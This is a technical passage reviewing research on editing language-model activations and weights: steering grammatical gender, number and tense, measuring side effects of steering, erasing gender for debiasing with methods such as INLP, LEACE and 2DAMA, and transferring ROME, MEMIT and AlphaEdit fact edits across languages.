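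The researchers tested whether the classifiers depended on multilingual features, meaning those on the lists of at least two languages, by removing them from the activations. Removing all of them reduced the classifiers' average performance on Llama to 61 percent, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64 percent. A fairly small set of features therefore carries most of the grammatical information that the classifiers use.

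Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on the classifiers had less effect on the model's output, so the features a classifier relies on may not be the ones the model uses to write. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes a similar gap for whole languages. Suppressing a single French feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French intact.

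Different grammatical properties share some features. The multilingual features for two properties overlapped by 13.9 percent on average, but those for singular and masculine overlapped by 40.6 percent. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the higher overlap to words that express both, such as French *il* ("he"). The ending of Spanish *cansado* also marks both masculine and singular. Turning up a shared feature could therefore change number as well as gender, so it is especially important to test selectivity for this pair.

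### Changing one feature during translation

The translation experiment used short sentences in English, French and German, plus Turkish for number and tense. The French examples below show what the sentences in each pair shared and where they differed.

| Property | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | *Louis a accepté, parce qu'il* | *Charlotte a accepté, parce qu'elle* |
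| Number | *Le docteur est* | *Les docteurs sont* |
| Tense | *Louis marche parce qu'il est* | *Louis marchait parce qu'il était* |

In the gender pair, only the name and the pronoun differ ("Louis accepted because he", "Charlotte accepted because she"), and the English and German examples follow the same pattern. None of them contains an article or adjective that would have to match the person's gender, so this is an easier test than the Spanish sentence about the doctor. The number pair is closer to the Spanish sentence because its article, noun and verb all change.

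The researchers chose by hand one multilingual feature each for masculine, singular and past, looking for those with the most easily interpreted activation patterns. While the model translated a sentence, they clamped the chosen feature to a high value at the latest position in each step, then compared the result with an unedited translation of the same sentence. They did this for 64 sentences in each setting.

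To score the results, the researchers ran both translations through the unedited model and applied the classifiers. Efficacy was the share of sentences in which the label for the edited property changed. Selectivity was the share in which no other label changed. The paper presents both in bar charts by property and language, without exact figures. Changing one feature often changed the intended property, but for some properties it often failed to. Changes to other properties were generally very rare, despite the overlap between singular and masculine.

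Neither score measures whether the words agree. In a simplified example, every feminine word adds 1 to the sum of the activations and every masculine word subtracts 1. *La nueva médica está cansado* scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the classifier labels it feminine and the edit counts as a success. The selectivity score doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the sentence is still singular and in the present tense. Real classifiers combine thousands of numbers with learned weights, but they too can give the right label to a sentence with one wrong word. Under this definition of efficacy, a garbled translation also counts as a success if its label happens to change.

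The few examples that the researchers printed in full, which apply the same kind of edit to ordinary sentences, are more informative about agreement. The sentences come from Flores-101, a collection of texts translated into 101 languages. One French sentence says that few people consider certain animals to be dinosaurs, since they have wings and can fly. Without the edit, the model translated it into Spanish as *Pocos los consideran dinosaurios porque tienen alas y pueden volar*. With the singular feature turned up, the translation became *Pocos lo consideran como un dinosaurio, ya que tiene alas y puede volar*.

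In this example, the edit changed the whole agreement chain. "Them" became "it", "dinosaurs" became "a dinosaur", and both verbs that describe the animal became singular. *Pocos* ("few"), its verb *consideran*, and *alas* ("wings") correctly stayed plural. An edit that made every word singular would have changed those too.

In another example, an edit meant to change one person's gender changed everyone's, though the grammar stayed correct. In the English sentence, a man was greeted by Singapore's deputy prime minister and held talks with its prime minister, both also men. Turning up the feminine feature made all three women in the German translation. *Er* ("he") became *sie* ("she"), and *dem stellvertretenden Premierminister* became *der stellvertretenden Premierministerin*, with the article matching the new noun.

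The edits could also affect the choice of words. In a translation from Turkish into English, turning up the past-tense feature changed "is showing" to "showed" as intended. It also replaced "the chimney of the plant" with "the reactor".

These are examples the researchers selected, so they show that editing one model feature can change several words correctly, but not how often it does. In other cases, the edit failed or produced nonsense. The best edit strength also varied by property and language. At extreme strengths, the model could repeat the same token indefinitely.

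### Where, how long and how strongly to edit

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) examined these problems more systematically, though only in English. They changed tense and aspect. Aspect expresses whether an action is, for example, ongoing ("she is driving") or completed ("she has driven"). As with agreement, several words have to fit together. Turning "is driving" into "has driven" requires changing both words, because changing only the first would give "has driving".

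They found a direction for each tense and aspect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each time the model produced a token, they added the direction to one layer's activation at the latest position. The models had three tasks: write any sentence, repeat a given sentence, or convert a sentence to another tense or aspect after seeing examples. As in the translation experiment, classifiers decided whether the edit had worked, but this time an output didn't count toward efficacy if it lacked a verb or was too repetitive.

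When the models could write any sentence, and with the best layer and strength for each case, efficacy was as follows.

| Model | Tense | Aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 51% |

Efficacy was lower on the other two tasks, between 18 and 73 percent. There the edit had to work against a prompt that called for a different tense or aspect, much as an edit toward *nueva* has to work against *El*. Aspect may have been harder to change than tense because it more often involves several words, but the experiment didn't test this.

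For a few sentences, Klerings and colleagues also varied where the edit acted. In one case, Llama's task was to repeat "It is snowing." while the edit pushed it toward the past tense.

| Where the edit acted | Output |
|---|---|
| On every part of the verb in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only on the last part of the verb in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| On the output token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
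| On the verb in the output | It is snowing. |
| On every token in the output | It was a day… |

The edit worked best just before the verb because the model uses the activation at "It" to predict "is" or "was". An edit at "is" comes too late to change that word. Continuing the edit through the whole output did change the tense, but the sentence no longer mentioned snow. In Spanish, the corresponding point for a gender edit would be before the article. Because "snowing" is the same in both tenses, this example doesn't show whether later words would change to match a brief edit, as they do in the fourth row of the invented example above.

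The right strength for an edit was usually between 5 and 25 for Llama and between 100 and 250 for Qwen, whose activations are larger. Later layers also tended to need stronger edits for the same reason. A strength that works in one model or layer may therefore do nothing in another, or may garble the text.

Subtracting the old tense as well as adding the new one lowered an edit's efficacy by an average of 4 percent in Llama and 12.5 percent in Qwen, perhaps because it changed the activation too much. Subtracting only as much of the old tense as the activation contained mostly avoided the loss.

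Even successful edits often changed what the sentence was about. The unedited Llama, when asked for any sentence, described a sunset over the ocean, but when pushed toward the present tense, it wrote about a 25-year-old vegetarian woman. In the repetition task, "He has thought about this" became "He had not thought about anything else", which has the intended tense but a different meaning. The researchers measured these shifts with BERTScore, which rates similarity in meaning and gives identical texts a 1. The similarity between edited and unedited outputs averaged 0.56 when the models could write anything and 0.77 when they converted a given sentence. Editing one word of a translation may therefore change the meaning less than the same edit in free writing, because the source text restricts the content.

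Errors can also build up when an edit acts at every token. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports replacing each activation in Llama 2 7B with a version converted to the other gender. The conversion was slightly inaccurate, and repeating it made the text less fluent and lost information about the person's profession. A gentler version of the method removed every marker of the original gender that the researchers looked for, with little effect on fluency or profession.

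The same study tested ordinary vector addition on single predictions. In 92.6 percent of cases, the edited model gave words of the intended gender more probability than words of the original gender. But a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender from the edited activation 99.3 percent of the time. Adding a feminine vector doesn't necessarily erase the masculine information, which may help explain how an edit could change some words and miss others. If *cansado* depends on a part of the activation that the edit doesn't change, it could stay masculine after *médica*.

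*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), on changing the language a model answers in, found similar limits. Some settings worked well, but strong or poorly placed edits changed the meaning, caused formatting errors or made the output collapse.

### Effects on other properties

The two studies of grammatical edits seem to disagree about selectivity. Brinkmann and colleagues found that unwanted changes were very rare, whereas Klerings and colleagues reported selectivity below 50 percent on average. Much of the difference could come from their definitions. Brinkmann and colleagues counted every translation in which the other properties stayed the same, whether or not the edit had worked. Klerings and colleagues counted an output only if the other properties stayed the same and the edit had worked. An edit that did nothing would score 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second.

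Even so, Klerings and colleagues found that changing tense often changed aspect too, and vice versa. This is surprising because the directions for tense and aspect were almost at right angles (their cosine similarity averaged 0.05 in Llama and 0.12 in Qwen), so moving along one should barely affect the other.

The explanation may lie in the layers after the edit. Suppose an activation has two values, the first for plural and the second for feminine. A gender edit adds (0, 1), which leaves the plural value unchanged. But if a later layer adds half of the feminine value to the plural value, the change becomes (0.5, 1), and the edit has also made the noun slightly plural. A number edit, (1, 0), passes through the same layer unchanged. The gender edit therefore affects number, but not the reverse, even though the two directions are at right angles where the edit is made.

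Side effects of this lopsided kind are common in edits to broader behaviors. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how changing one behavior affected others, using a list of 67 that included thoroughness, concision and refusal. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each model, about 50 of the behaviors responded reliably to steering. For each of these, they generated answers at five steering strengths, and another language model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

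Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a side effect that chance was unlikely to explain. On average, steering one behavior changed 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Vectors in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects weren't just caused by disturbing the activations.

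The similarity between two steering directions poorly predicted these side effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation, and the best of several alternatives explained 23 percent. One reason is that each pair has a single similarity score, but its two side effects often differ. Among pairs in which each behavior affected the other, the two effects were opposite in 18 to 26 percent. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering toward thoroughness made answers admit more uncertainty, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made them less thorough.

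Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating what later layers would do to the edit. From ordinary, unedited text, they learned a table of numbers W that approximates how activations change between the edited layer and one a few layers later. They also trained a classifier direction r to recognize each behavior at the later layer. The predicted side effect of a steering direction v is then

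predicted effect = (Wv)·r

In the example with two numbers, Wv is (0.5, 1) and the classifier direction for plural is (1, 0), so the formula predicts an effect of 0.5. Comparing v and r directly would give zero. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be strongest, the method was right about whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50 to 58 percent.

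None of the 67 behaviors was grammatical. Grammar may be easier to isolate, because the doctor's gender affects only some of the words in an answer, while thoroughness can affect every sentence. But a gender direction at right angles to a number direction is weak evidence that editing one will leave the other unchanged. The same formula could estimate the risk before anyone edits the model, with v as the gender direction and r as a classifier for the plural.

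## Can gender be removed from a model without harming agreement?

Most people who want to remove gender from a language model want it to stop associating doctors with men and nurses with women, and aren't thinking about grammar. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) uses the English prompt "The salesperson laughed because". A model without stereotypes should give "he" and "she" about equal probability as the next word, but after "The king laughed because" it should still give "he" a higher probability.

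In translation, a stereotype can determine the form of several words. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) tests OPUS-MT, a family of translation models, on English sentences about a mechanic. When the English didn't reveal the mechanic's gender, the models used only masculine nouns, such as Spanish *el mecánico*. When the English made clear that the mechanic was a woman, the Spanish, French and Ukrainian translations included both masculine and feminine forms, but the Russian ones were still all masculine.

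An English model without any information about gender would get little wrong except pronouns and nouns such as "queen". A Spanish model needs gender for agreement in *La nueva médica está cansada* ("The new female doctor is tired"), and also in *la cortina blanca* ("the white curtain"), where nobody's gender is involved.

Suppose an edit removed all gender information from the activations, and the model then chose masculine or feminine at random for each of the four gendered words in the doctor sentence. Only two of the sixteen combinations agree, so one sentence in eight would be coherent. A real model could do better by matching each word to earlier ones, unless the edit also removed gender information about those words.

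### Removing one direction after another

The simplest form of erasure, a projection, subtracts the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, found that gender was spread over dozens of directions or more, so they repeated this step many times. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear classifier, which predicts gender from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The weights define a direction w₁. Subtracting that direction from every activation makes the sum zero, so the classifier becomes useless. A second classifier then learns from what is left, the method subtracts its direction too, and so on until a new classifier can only guess. With every direction scaled to length one, the result after n rounds is

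h̃ = h − (h·w₁)w₁ − (h·w₂)w₂ − … − (h·wₙ)wₙ

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, an older system that gives each English word one fixed embedding. They used the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women and 7,500 neutral ones. Before the edit, a linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, no better than chance. But a small neural network, which can use nonlinear patterns, still recovered gender 85 percent of the time.

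INLP therefore hides gender only from linear classifiers, and only on average over a whole dataset. A classifier might fail to predict gender across the whole dataset but still succeed among nurses. To reduce this risk, the researchers also tried training each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may be able to use gender information that a linear erasure method leaves behind. That would be bad for debiasing, but it could also preserve agreement. If the model's Spanish sentences still agree after such an edit, incomplete erasure might be the only reason.

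Thirty-five rounds also remove more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared them with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

### The smallest edit that hides gender

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) explains why one direction can be enough. It proves that when, and only when, every group has the same average activation, a linear predictor that uses the activations does no better than one that ignores them, by the usual measures of training error. To hide gender from a linear predictor, an edit therefore only has to make the masculine and feminine averages equal. Of the many edits that would do that, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average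 squared distance.

The method first subtracts the overall average μ and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction that separates the two averages, keeps only the part of the activation along it, and reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original activation gives

h̃ = h − R⁻¹PR(h − μ)

where R is the rescaling, R⁻¹ reverses it and P is the projection onto the direction that separates the averages. With two groups, LEACE moves each activation along the line between their averages, just as the single projection does. The rescaling only affects how far. It takes into account which numbers tend to vary together for reasons unrelated to gender.

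The researchers applied LEACE to BERT's activations for short English biographies. A classifier that used the edited activations to predict people's professions was 77.3 percent accurate, down from 79.3. The typical gap between its accuracy for men and for women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, so the activations still contained information related to gender.

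*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that two groups with equal averages can still be distinguishable. Suppose that along some direction every feminine example has the value 1, while nine in ten masculine examples have the value 0 and the tenth has the value 10. Both averages are 1, so the condition for LEACE holds, but a randomly chosen feminine example has a higher value than a randomly chosen masculine one 90 percent of the time.

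These tests don't require the model to write anything. The LEACE paper also reports one that does, which erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer. The table shows how well some of the models then predicted ordinary text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | Parts of speech erased |
|---|---|---|---|
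| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 |

The edited Pythia did worse than a program that predicts each token only from how common it is, which would score 2.66 on the text used for Pythia. Erasing random directions did almost no harm, which suggests that the damage came from losing part-of-speech information rather than from the editing itself. Gender affects fewer words than part of speech does, so erasing it would probably do less harm. But even a method designed to change as little as possible can do great harm if the model depends on the property it removes.

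### Reversing a property instead of erasing it

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, pushed a property to its opposite value instead of removing it. Their method, AlterRep, first uses INLP to find the relevant directions. If h₀ is what remains of the activation after erasing all of them, the edited activation is

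h̃ = h₀ + α(|h·w₁|w₁ + |h·w₂|w₂ + …)

The vertical bars make every amount positive, so each classifier gives the chosen answer, and α sets the strength of the edit. In the earlier toy example, erasure turned the masculine (3, −2) into (3, 0). AlterRep with α = 4 instead turns (3, −2) into (3, 8), which is strongly feminine.

The researchers used AlterRep to change whether BERT represents a word as inside a relative clause, rather than to change gender or number directly. They studied sentences such as "The skater that the officers love is happy". To predict "is", a model has to treat the verb as outside the relative clause "that the officers love" and match it to "skater". The researchers found eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them, using only sentences with past-tense verbs to keep visible number agreement out of the directions. Then they hid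 "is" and edited BERT's activation at that position to represent it as inside the clause.

BERT became more likely to choose "are". Without the edit, it gave the wrong verb about 8 percent of the probability it divided between "is" and "are". The edit raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7 of 12. Pushing the activation the other way, further "outside the clause", reduced the share by at most 2 points, partly because there were few errors to correct. Neither edit had a significant effect on sentences where both nouns had the same number, or on sentences without a relative clause.

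So an edit can affect agreement without altering number, by changing which noun appears to be the verb's subject. Classifiers could detect relative clauses in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verb as English grammar predicts. A layer where a classifier easily detects gender therefore isn't necessarily a good place to remove it.

In a Spanish sentence, reversing gender seems safer than erasing it. If an edit turns masculine into feminine, the later words still have a definite gender to match, but if it erases gender, they have none. Reversal doesn't make a model fair, though, because it would replace the assumption that doctors are men with the assumption that they are women.

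### A person's gender and a noun's gender

A debiasing edit could leave much of Spanish agreement intact if it changed only how the model represents people's gender. Nouns such as *cortina* ("curtain") are feminine regardless of what the model assumes about doctors' gender. Whether such an edit is possible depends on how separately models represent a person's gender and a noun's grammatical gender.

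Early word embeddings mixed grammatical gender with gender stereotypes. In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) measured Italian words along the direction from *lei* ("she") to *lui* ("he"). The masculine noun *secolo* ("century") scored 0.073, and the feminine *zuppa* ("soup") scored −0.079. On the corresponding English scale, "manager" scored 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10. By this measure, grammatical gender affected these Italian nouns about as much as stereotypes affected the English ones.

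The likely cause is agreement. Embeddings of this kind reflect the words that appear near a given word. *Gita* ("trip", feminine) appears near *lunga* ("long"), while *viaggio* ("journey", masculine) appears near *lungo*. Gonen and colleagues compared 529 pairs of inanimate nouns. Italian pairs with the same gender had an average similarity of 0.442, against 0.385 for pairs with different genders. The English translations of the same two sets differed by only 0.009 in average similarity.

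A standard debiasing method set every noun's score on the he–she scale to zero, but the Italian difference barely shrank, from 0.057 to 0.049, because most of the gender information lay elsewhere in the embeddings. Changing the training text so that the words around each noun were all feminine reduced the difference to 0.013. This made the embeddings a better measure of meaning, but a model that has to write Italian can't learn agreement from text that doesn't contain it.

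Another possibility is that a noun's gender affects how people think about the object. In a famous experiment, German speakers reportedly described bridges with stereotypically feminine adjectives, matching *Brücke*, while Spanish speakers used masculine ones, matching *puente*. Two attempts to replicate it failed. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (Kann, 2019) reduced words to their dictionary forms to remove agreement and reported evidence against this effect in nine languages. *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (Williams, Cotterell and colleagues, 2020) also used dictionary forms but found a statistically significant link between nouns' genders and the adjectives used with them in all six languages studied. It didn't examine whether stereotypes explained the link.

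The link between a noun's gender and the adjectives used with it seems to come mostly from the noun's meaning. If a language's words for fruit happened to be mostly feminine, "ripe" would often describe feminine nouns, but not because of their gender. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (Stanczak, Du and colleagues, 2023) took each noun's meaning into account in five languages, including Spanish and Hebrew. The remaining effect of gender on adjective choice was close to zero and not statistically significant. This is encouraging for debiasing because it suggests that, apart from agreement, the training text doesn't tie curtains to women.

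### Evidence that models keep the two apart

More recent models also seem to separate the two kinds of gender fairly well. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) studied four small models for Spanish or French. For each language, they put about 6,000 nouns for things, half of them masculine, into neutral sentences. They used the difference between the average masculine and feminine embeddings as a direction for grammatical gender, then removed that direction by projection.

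After removing the direction for grammatical gender, the researchers measured the remaining gaps along another direction, based on words associated with men and women. The gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things shrank by 96 to 99 percent, but pairs of profession words, such as *profesor* and *profesora*, kept 76 to 92 percent of theirs. The paper also describes measuring along the removed direction, but every gap there would be zero, which doesn't fit the published scores.

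Debiasing requires the reverse, removing assumptions about people's gender while keeping the grammatical gender of words like "curtain". Xiao and Li didn't test that, or have the models write any text. The separation also may not extend to every kind of model. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of image generators, found that French prompts with feminine grammar reduced the share of men in Flux's pictures by 37.7 percentage points compared with English prompts. In some other cases, especially with DALL-E 3, feminine grammar led to more men, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection by earlier debiasing.

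### Removing stereotypes from a translation model

Limisiewicz and colleagues come closest to testing a debiasing edit on agreement. Their weight edit, 2DAMA, is meant to remove stereotypes but keep factual gender, such as the fact that a king is a man. To tell the two apart, they collected activations from one set of prompts with 219 professions that English doesn't mark for gender and another with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". In the translation prompts, the model had to translate sentences such as "The X is there" into German or Czech. A German translation would start with *Der* or *Die*.

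In each edited layer, the method uses LEACE to erase the stereotypes but keeps directions that are much more closely related to factual gender. Apart from adding a constant, this erasure multiplies by a matrix Q, so the researchers could build it into the model by replacing the weights W with QW.

In English, the edit reduced the effect of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she" by 45 to 51 percent in three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It also reduced the effect of factual gender by 36 to 40 percent, so the edited models were less likely to use "he" for a king as well as for a salesperson.

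For translation, the researchers edited ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter model. They tested it on English sentences that reveal the gender of a person with a particular profession, and checked whether the profession word in the translation had the right gender. The first two rows of the table give chrF, which measures translation quality by counting matching character sequences.

| | German, before | German, after | Czech, before | Czech, after |
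|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality when translating from English | 58.1 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 49.9 |
| Quality when translating into English | 57.0 | 56.7 | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage when gender fits the stereotype | 30.5 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 18.0 |
| Advantage for men over women | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 14.6 |

The edit made the model rely less on stereotypes in both languages, but in Czech it also made the model much less accurate for women than for men. A version that kept more factual gender information narrowed this gap to 7.2 points but debiased the model less. In German, the same setting overcorrected, making the model 10.1 points more accurate for women than for men.

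Translations into German and Czech became worse, while those into English hardly changed. Broken agreement would produce this pattern, because a wrong ending lowers chrF. But chrF also falls if the model chooses a different word, and the edit came from prompts for translating into German and Czech, so it might have done more damage in those languages anyway. The gender test can't show whether agreement broke, because it covers only the profession word and not whether an adjective or verb matches it.

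Other debiasing experiments in gendered languages provide even less evidence about agreement. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) adapted its training prompts to French articles and adjectives and reduced bias in two French models. It measured success by how often a model preferred the stereotyped sentence in a pair, with 50 percent as the ideal. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) tested erasure on Spanish and French biographies, but the task was to predict professions. In the OPUS-MT study, debiasing sometimes led to too many feminine forms where the English didn't specify a gender. Such a translation can be biased toward feminine forms and still be grammatical.

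### Why the separation is incomplete

Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasing stereotypes would leave factual gender intact if the two signals lay along perpendicular directions and if, given the activation, neither provided further information about the other. They describe the second condition as "unlikely to hold", and their measurements are consistent with that. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the edit removed about 99 percent of the stereotype signal from each layer, along with 54 to 69 percent of the factual signal.

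The edit could partly separate factual gender from stereotypes because factual gender was concentrated in a few directions, while stereotypes were spread thinly over hundreds. Sparing only 12 to 22 directions per layer preserved at least 30 percent of the factual signal.

Grammatical gender may not be concentrated in the same way. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) edited the weights of six models (109 million to 3.2 billion parameters) to change their German articles. German *der* is the masculine article for a subject, but also the feminine article in the dative and genitive cases. Each edit was meant to switch the article for one combination of gender and case, for example from *der* to *die* before a masculine subject. They also trained on examples of all the other combinations to teach the method to leave those unchanged.

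The edits often changed the other combinations anyway, and edits for different combinations used many of the same weights. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models partly memorize which articles go with which contexts instead of relying only on a rule. The result is less certain for the models that generate text from left to right, because the researchers had to add a component that also reads the words after the article. But if models store grammatical gender partly as associations with particular words, a debiasing edit can't protect all of it by leaving a few directions unchanged.

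For objects, the two kinds of gender still seem separable in principle, because a model can get the gender of *cortina* from the word itself. Separating them is harder for *médica*, since the same information that marks the doctor as a woman also makes the adjectives feminine. A useful edit would have to stop the word "doctor" from influencing the choice between *El* and *La*, but still let that choice influence the words that follow. The edits to ALMA-R begin about two-thirds of the way through the layers, where the model may already have combined the two kinds of gender. An earlier edit, limited to the English word "doctor", might separate them better.

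## Does an edit made in English hold in other languages?

Suppose a researcher makes the earlier piano-to-guitar edit in English for a famous pianist. When asked about her in Spanish, the model might still name the piano, or it might name the guitar with the wrong article (*el* instead of *la*). Researchers have measured cross-language consistency mostly with facts like this one, and their tests would detect the wrong instrument but usually not the wrong article.

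### How ROME writes a new fact

ROME, the weight edit described earlier, treats the MLP in each layer as a lookup table. The MLP first turns an activation into a longer list of numbers, called the key, then multiplies the key by a table of weights W to produce the value. At the last token of the pianist's name, the key identifies her, and the value adds information about her to the activation.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, describe how ROME computes an edit:

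1. Run the model on the name after various random openings and average the keys. Call the result k₁.
2. Search for a value v₁ that makes the model answer "guitar" when it replaces the layer's output at the name.
3. Subtract the current output to get the residual, r₁ = v₁ − Wk₁. This is what the edit has to add.
4. Change W so that k₁ produces v₁, while disturbing the output for other keys as little as possible.

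After the edit, the output for any key k is

Wk + αr₁, where α = (k₁·C⁻¹k) / (k₁·C⁻¹k₁)

Here α is the share of the edit that a key receives, which equals 1 for k₁. C is a table of how heavily ordinary text uses each direction among the keys, and C⁻¹ gives less weight to the directions used most.

In a toy example, each key has two numbers and C gives the first direction four times the weight of the second. If k₁ is (2, 1), then C⁻¹k₁ is (0.5, 1), and an unrelated key (2, 0) receives a share of 1/2, compared with 4/5 without C. Real keys have thousands of numbers (14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B), so unrelated keys can receive much smaller shares.

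MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once by spreading the change over several layers and fitting each fact only approximately. AlphaEdit removes the part of MEMIT's change that would act on directions the model already uses heavily.

All three methods compute the change from text in the language of the edit. A Spanish question about the pianist produces a somewhat different key, so the edit may apply only weakly. Even if it does apply, r₁ may not be the right thing to add in Spanish.

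### English edits in four other languages

Verma and colleagues tested the three methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, using questions in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset in which each edit replaces a true fact with a false one. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The table shows the results for Llama after edits in English.

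| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.0% | 89.6% | 58.7% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| ROME | 50.8% | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |
| MEMIT | 5.2% | 13.0% | 7.1% | 8.7% | 0.9% |

AlphaEdit followed the expected pattern, with near-perfect efficacy in English, slightly lower in German and far lower in the other languages. ROME did better in German than in English, both here and on a second dataset, zsRE, where it scored 82.8 percent in German and 76.1 percent in English. MEMIT rarely worked even in English, so its row shows little about transfer between languages.

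AlphaEdit's 58.7 percent in Hindi probably overstates how well its edits transferred. Verma and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed the odds of the new answer against the old one. They averaged the changes on a logarithmic scale, and the next table shows these averages as the factors by which the odds changed.

| Edits with AlphaEdit | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
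| Made in English | 2,600 | 100 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Made in the language of the question | 2,600 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

An English edit typically multiplied the odds of the new answer over the old one by 2,600 in English, but by only 1.3 in Hindi. An efficacy near 50 percent may mean that the edit had almost no effect. When the researchers applied AlphaEdit to slightly later layers, the English odds barely changed on average, yet efficacy in English was still 52.7 percent.

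The second row shows that AlphaEdit is also weak in Hindi when the edit is made in Hindi, so failed transfer explains only part of the difference from English. When tested in German, edits made in English worked better than edits made in German.

ROME followed a similar pattern in Gemma, with factors of 13 in English, 1.9 in German and 1.3 or less in the others. With AlphaEdit, English edits to CounterFact facts strongly changed Gemma's answers in all five languages, but Urdu edits changed the English answers far more than the Urdu ones, which ordinary transfer of a fact wouldn't explain. On zsRE, English edits with AlphaEdit left Gemma's English odds almost unchanged.

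### Size and direction

An edit can fail in another language because too little of it arrives or because it pushes in the wrong direction. Verma and colleagues separate the two with a short calculation. Let r₂ be the residual that an edit made directly in German would add. The English edit adds αr₁ instead, where α is the share that the German key receives, so the gap is

g = r₂ − αr₁

The German residual r₂ has a part that points along r₁ and a part r⊥ at right angles to it:

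r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥, where γ = (r₂·r₁) / |r₁|²

Substituting this into the first equation gives

g = (γ − α)r₁ + r⊥

The two parts are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length of the gap, measured relative to the length of r₁:

|g|² / |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |r⊥|² / |r₁|²

The first term is the parallel part, where the edit has the right direction but the wrong size. The second is the orthogonal part, and making the English edit stronger or weaker cannot remove it.

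For ROME at layer 20 of Llama, the German averages were α = 0.212, γ = 0.470 and |r⊥|/|r₁| = 0.913. Putting them into the formula gives

(0.470 − 0.212)² + 0.913² = 0.067 + 0.834 = 0.900

The orthogonal part makes up 93 percent of this total. The calculation is only illustrative, because the formula holds for each fact separately and may not hold exactly for averages.

The gap after the English edit is 0.95, the square root of 0.900. Without any edit, α would be 0 and the gap would be 1.03, so the English edit covers only about 8 percent of the distance to a German edit. With the Hindi averages (0.025, 0.231 and 0.901), it covers less than 1 percent.

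The German answer can change even though most of the gap remains. Across facts and layers, the correlation between the size of the gap and the advantage of editing directly in the other language was only 0.11 to 0.22. The gap therefore helps explain why transfer is weak in general, but it only weakly predicts whether a particular fact will transfer.

The researchers checked whether they had edited the wrong layer. For each of 82 facts, they picked whichever of seven layers gave the smallest orthogonal part. This reduced the orthogonal part from 0.86–0.93 to 0.77–0.80, so a better choice of layer would remove only a little of the mismatch. They also used three kinds of statistical model to try to predict the residual in the other language from the English residual. At layer 20, none of them explained more than 4 percent of the variation.

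A comparison within English makes it less certain that these results mean each language stores its facts separately. For 21 facts, the researchers measured the orthogonal part between an English sentence and other ways of expressing the same fact.

| Other version of the fact | Orthogonal part |
|---|---|
| English, reworded | 0.72 |
| English, reversed ("Y is the capital of X") | 0.83 |
| German | 0.83 |
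| Urdu | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 1.03 |

Most of the mismatch appears even when the language stays the same, and translating into German adds no more mismatch than reversing the English sentence does. This may be because many different values would make the model give the new answer, and separate searches find different ones. Translating into Urdu, Hindi or Chinese adds further mismatch, but less than there is between two English wordings.

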